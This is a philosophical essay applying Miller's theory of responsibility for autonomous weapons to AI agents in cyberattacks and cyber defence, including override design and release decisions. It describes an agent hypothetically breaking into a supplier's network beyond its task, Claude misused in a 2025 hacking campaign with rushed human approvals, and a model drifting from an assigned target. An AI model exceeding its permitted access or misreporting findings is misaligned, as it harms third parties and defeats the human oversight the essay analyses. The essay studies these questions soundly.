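Miller's account of who is responsible for what a machine does comes from his work on weapons. Miller and Bossomaier call a weapon "human in-the-loop" if it can't deliver lethal force until a person decides it should. A "human on-the-loop" weapon can attack without that decision, but a person can override it. With a "human out-of-the-loop" weapon, nobody can intervene once someone has programmed and activated it.

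They compare someone who uses an out-of-the-loop weapon, which no one can override once it is activated, to a villain who has trained his dogs to kill on command. He gives them the scent of a victim's clothing, and they chase the victim deep into a forest, where the villain can no longer call them off. If the dogs kill the victim, the villain is guilty of murder. He would be just as guilty if the scent belonged to a whole class of people and he didn't know which of them the dogs would find. Similarly, whoever programs and activates an out-of-the-loop weapon is fully responsible for the people it kills, and the weapon can't bear the blame even though no one can override it.

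Machines can't bear moral responsibility, in their view, because they don't choose their ultimate ends and don't recognise moral properties such as innocence. A programmer can only give a machine a non-moral substitute, such as a rule against firing at anyone who isn't carrying a weapon or wearing a certain uniform. The substitute will sometimes fail, because a civilian may carry a gun for protection and a terrorist may hide a bomb under her dress. In 2024 they limited several of these claims to existing computers. Miller was more confident in October 2025, when he wrote that AI will probably never be able to mimic the moral judgement of competent soldiers.

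The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that autonomous weapons do leave a gap in responsibility. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could act unpredictably. The commander didn't order the attack and couldn't control the aircraft's choice. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use these weapons.

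Miller replies that politicians and commanders are responsible for unjust deaths if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators share the responsibility if they knew. He accepts that the law may have a gap here, but thinks institutions can close it by attaching duties and penalties to particular jobs. He and Sparrow would both ban out-of-the-loop weapons, Sparrow because he thinks nobody would be responsible for the deaths, and Miller because he thinks people who do without an override are abandoning a responsibility they still have.

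### When nobody intended the harm

The villain wanted his victim dead, which makes his case too easy. A better comparison for Sparrow's aircraft is a man whose guard dogs escape from his warehouse and kill a passer-by. He may be guilty of negligence, but he isn't a murderer. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch in the amount of responsibility, so a gap can exist even when somebody is partly responsible.

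Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test its website, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network to find a password. Neither the developer nor the company wanted this. Miller and Bossomaier count harm from culpable negligence as a security issue, so Miller would presumably ask what precautions each of them took. If the developer knew that its agents sometimes exceeded their instructions and sold them without adequate safeguards, it was fairly clearly negligent. If everyone took reasonable care, Miller could still call the developer liable, because he distinguishes liability from blameworthiness. The developer might have to pay for the damage even though nobody deserves blame. That answer is reasonable for a stolen password but less satisfying when people die, which is the case Sparrow cared about.

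Miller understands collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which each person holds together with others for a shared end. This idea is harder to apply to AI agents. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that responsibility gaps in AI reduce to two older problems, collective agency and "many hands", in which many people contribute to one outcome. Miller's theory deals with many hands, which seems to favour him, but it counts an action as joint only if the participants act for a shared end. Weapons designers share the end of killing enemy combatants, because they make weapons for that purpose. Anthropic did not share the Chinese hackers' end, and nobody had the end of breaking into the supplier's network. Miller would have to rely on joint omissions, in which several people together fail to prevent something. He allows for these, but we can judge an omission culpable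 only if we already know what each person ought to have done, and the dispute over AI agents is mostly about those duties.

Agents also do not always keep to the ends that people give them. In a second experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attacks on a weakened research version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model at first concluded that there was nothing to find, and the researcher later had to tell it not to switch to a different cipher. It eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Miller could say that switching ciphers would have changed only the means, since a person had set the overall aim of finding something new. That is plausible, and Claude hurt nobody. But an agent that changed targets in the same way on a live network could do serious harm without ever choosing an ultimate end, so Miller's point about ends does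 not remove the danger.

Miller (2023) says in *Robots, institutional roles and collective ends* that robots in institutions should do specialised tasks in limited domains under tight human control. A general-purpose agent with internet access is close to the opposite. His principles therefore support giving such agents narrow permissions. For example, an agent testing a website would have no access to a supplier's systems.

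### Overrides at machine speed

For Miller, an override requires that the operator can shut the weapon down, or take over from the machine even though the weapon will then perform much worse. Shutting it down must also leave its users no worse off than if they had never handed control to the machine. He applies this to a warship facing a large squadron of aircraft with no civilians nearby. A person couldn't judge each target separately, but Miller thinks it is enough that commanders set the targets in advance and that a built-in delay gives someone a chance to stop the system. He finds it harder to decide the case of a lone suicide bomber carrying a massive bomb towards a city, where civilians near the bomber make a moral judgement necessary but there is no time to make one.

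Cyber defence raises both problems. *Weaponising AI* (2026), an article in *Survival*, warns that operations which once took specialists days can now take minutes, too fast for any human defender to respond. If someone had to approve every defensive step, there would often be no defence at all. A system that only disconnects infected office computers on its owner's network is like the warship, in that the owner can write the rules beforehand, switch the system off and reconnect any computer disconnected by mistake. But if the computers run equipment on a hospital ward, a mistake could kill a patient, and Miller's reasoning would call for a person to decide.

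A system that automatically strikes back is much closer to the suicide bomber case. Attackers often work through other people's machines, so a counterstrike might disable a clinic's server. Checking who owns the server takes time that the system was supposed to save. Self-spreading malware is worse still. Miller and Bossomaier point out that nobody can switch off a biological agent after its release, and the same can be true of a worm. One can infer that Miller would reject automatic retaliation with such malware, even against a state that had attacked first.

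A human decision is also worth little if the person making it doesn't understand the situation. In one sequence that Anthropic documents from the 2025 campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then the operator took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. This formally kept a human in the loop, but Miller wants the people in charge to have enough time and information to judge reliably, and he warns analysts against relying too much on AI. Ten minutes is not long to check findings that the model may have fabricated. Defenders who approve an AI system's recommendations as quickly would have the same problem.

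### Who decides on release

Both the hackers and Anthropic could stop Claude, and over ten days Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts as it identified them. A private company could therefore interrupt what it believed was a foreign state's intelligence operation.

Companies also decide who gets these tools. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) described Mythos as still unreleased at the end of July. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later defended Anthropic's record by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled by China. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay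 for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also announced a six-week delay for its next frontier model, which Amodei said he might extend if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. If so, misuse isn't solely the hackers' fault, and Miller would probably agree that developers have a duty to hold back a model with poor safeguards.

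AI companies should not necessarily make these decisions alone. A company has a commercial interest in when it releases a product, and refusing customers because of the government that controls them is partly a national security decision. Amodei himself proposes principles for legislation. The philosophical article *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether someone could take responsibility for AI-caused harm simply by saying so. Miller's approach suggests that a chief executive's declaration isn't enough. He would want institutions to give particular people the duty to approve or refuse a release, with penalties if they do it badly.

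Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. In 2025 Anthropic justified releasing capable models partly on the ground that defenders need them, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the campaign. Miller's principle of necessity would support releasing a model first to people who maintain important software, and only later to the general public. In return, those early users would have duties such as protecting their access and fixing the flaws they find. These duties would form part of what Miller and Bossomaier call a web of prevention, a combination of technical measures, rules and institutional roles that guards against a threat.

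Anthropic gave the US government an advance copy of its cryptographic results, which was harmless because they affected no system in use. If a model instead found a serious flaw in software that millions of people rely on, a government that heard early could help fix it or keep it secret and use it against a rival. Anthropic says that researchers, governments and industry need to work out how to handle such discoveries. Miller and Bossomaier can't simply tell governments to disclose everything, because they include offensive cyberweapons in the web of prevention. But while a government keeps a flaw secret, its own citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. And if a company handed over the flaw so that the government could use it in a covert attack, the company would share responsibility for the harm, much like Miller's weapons designers.
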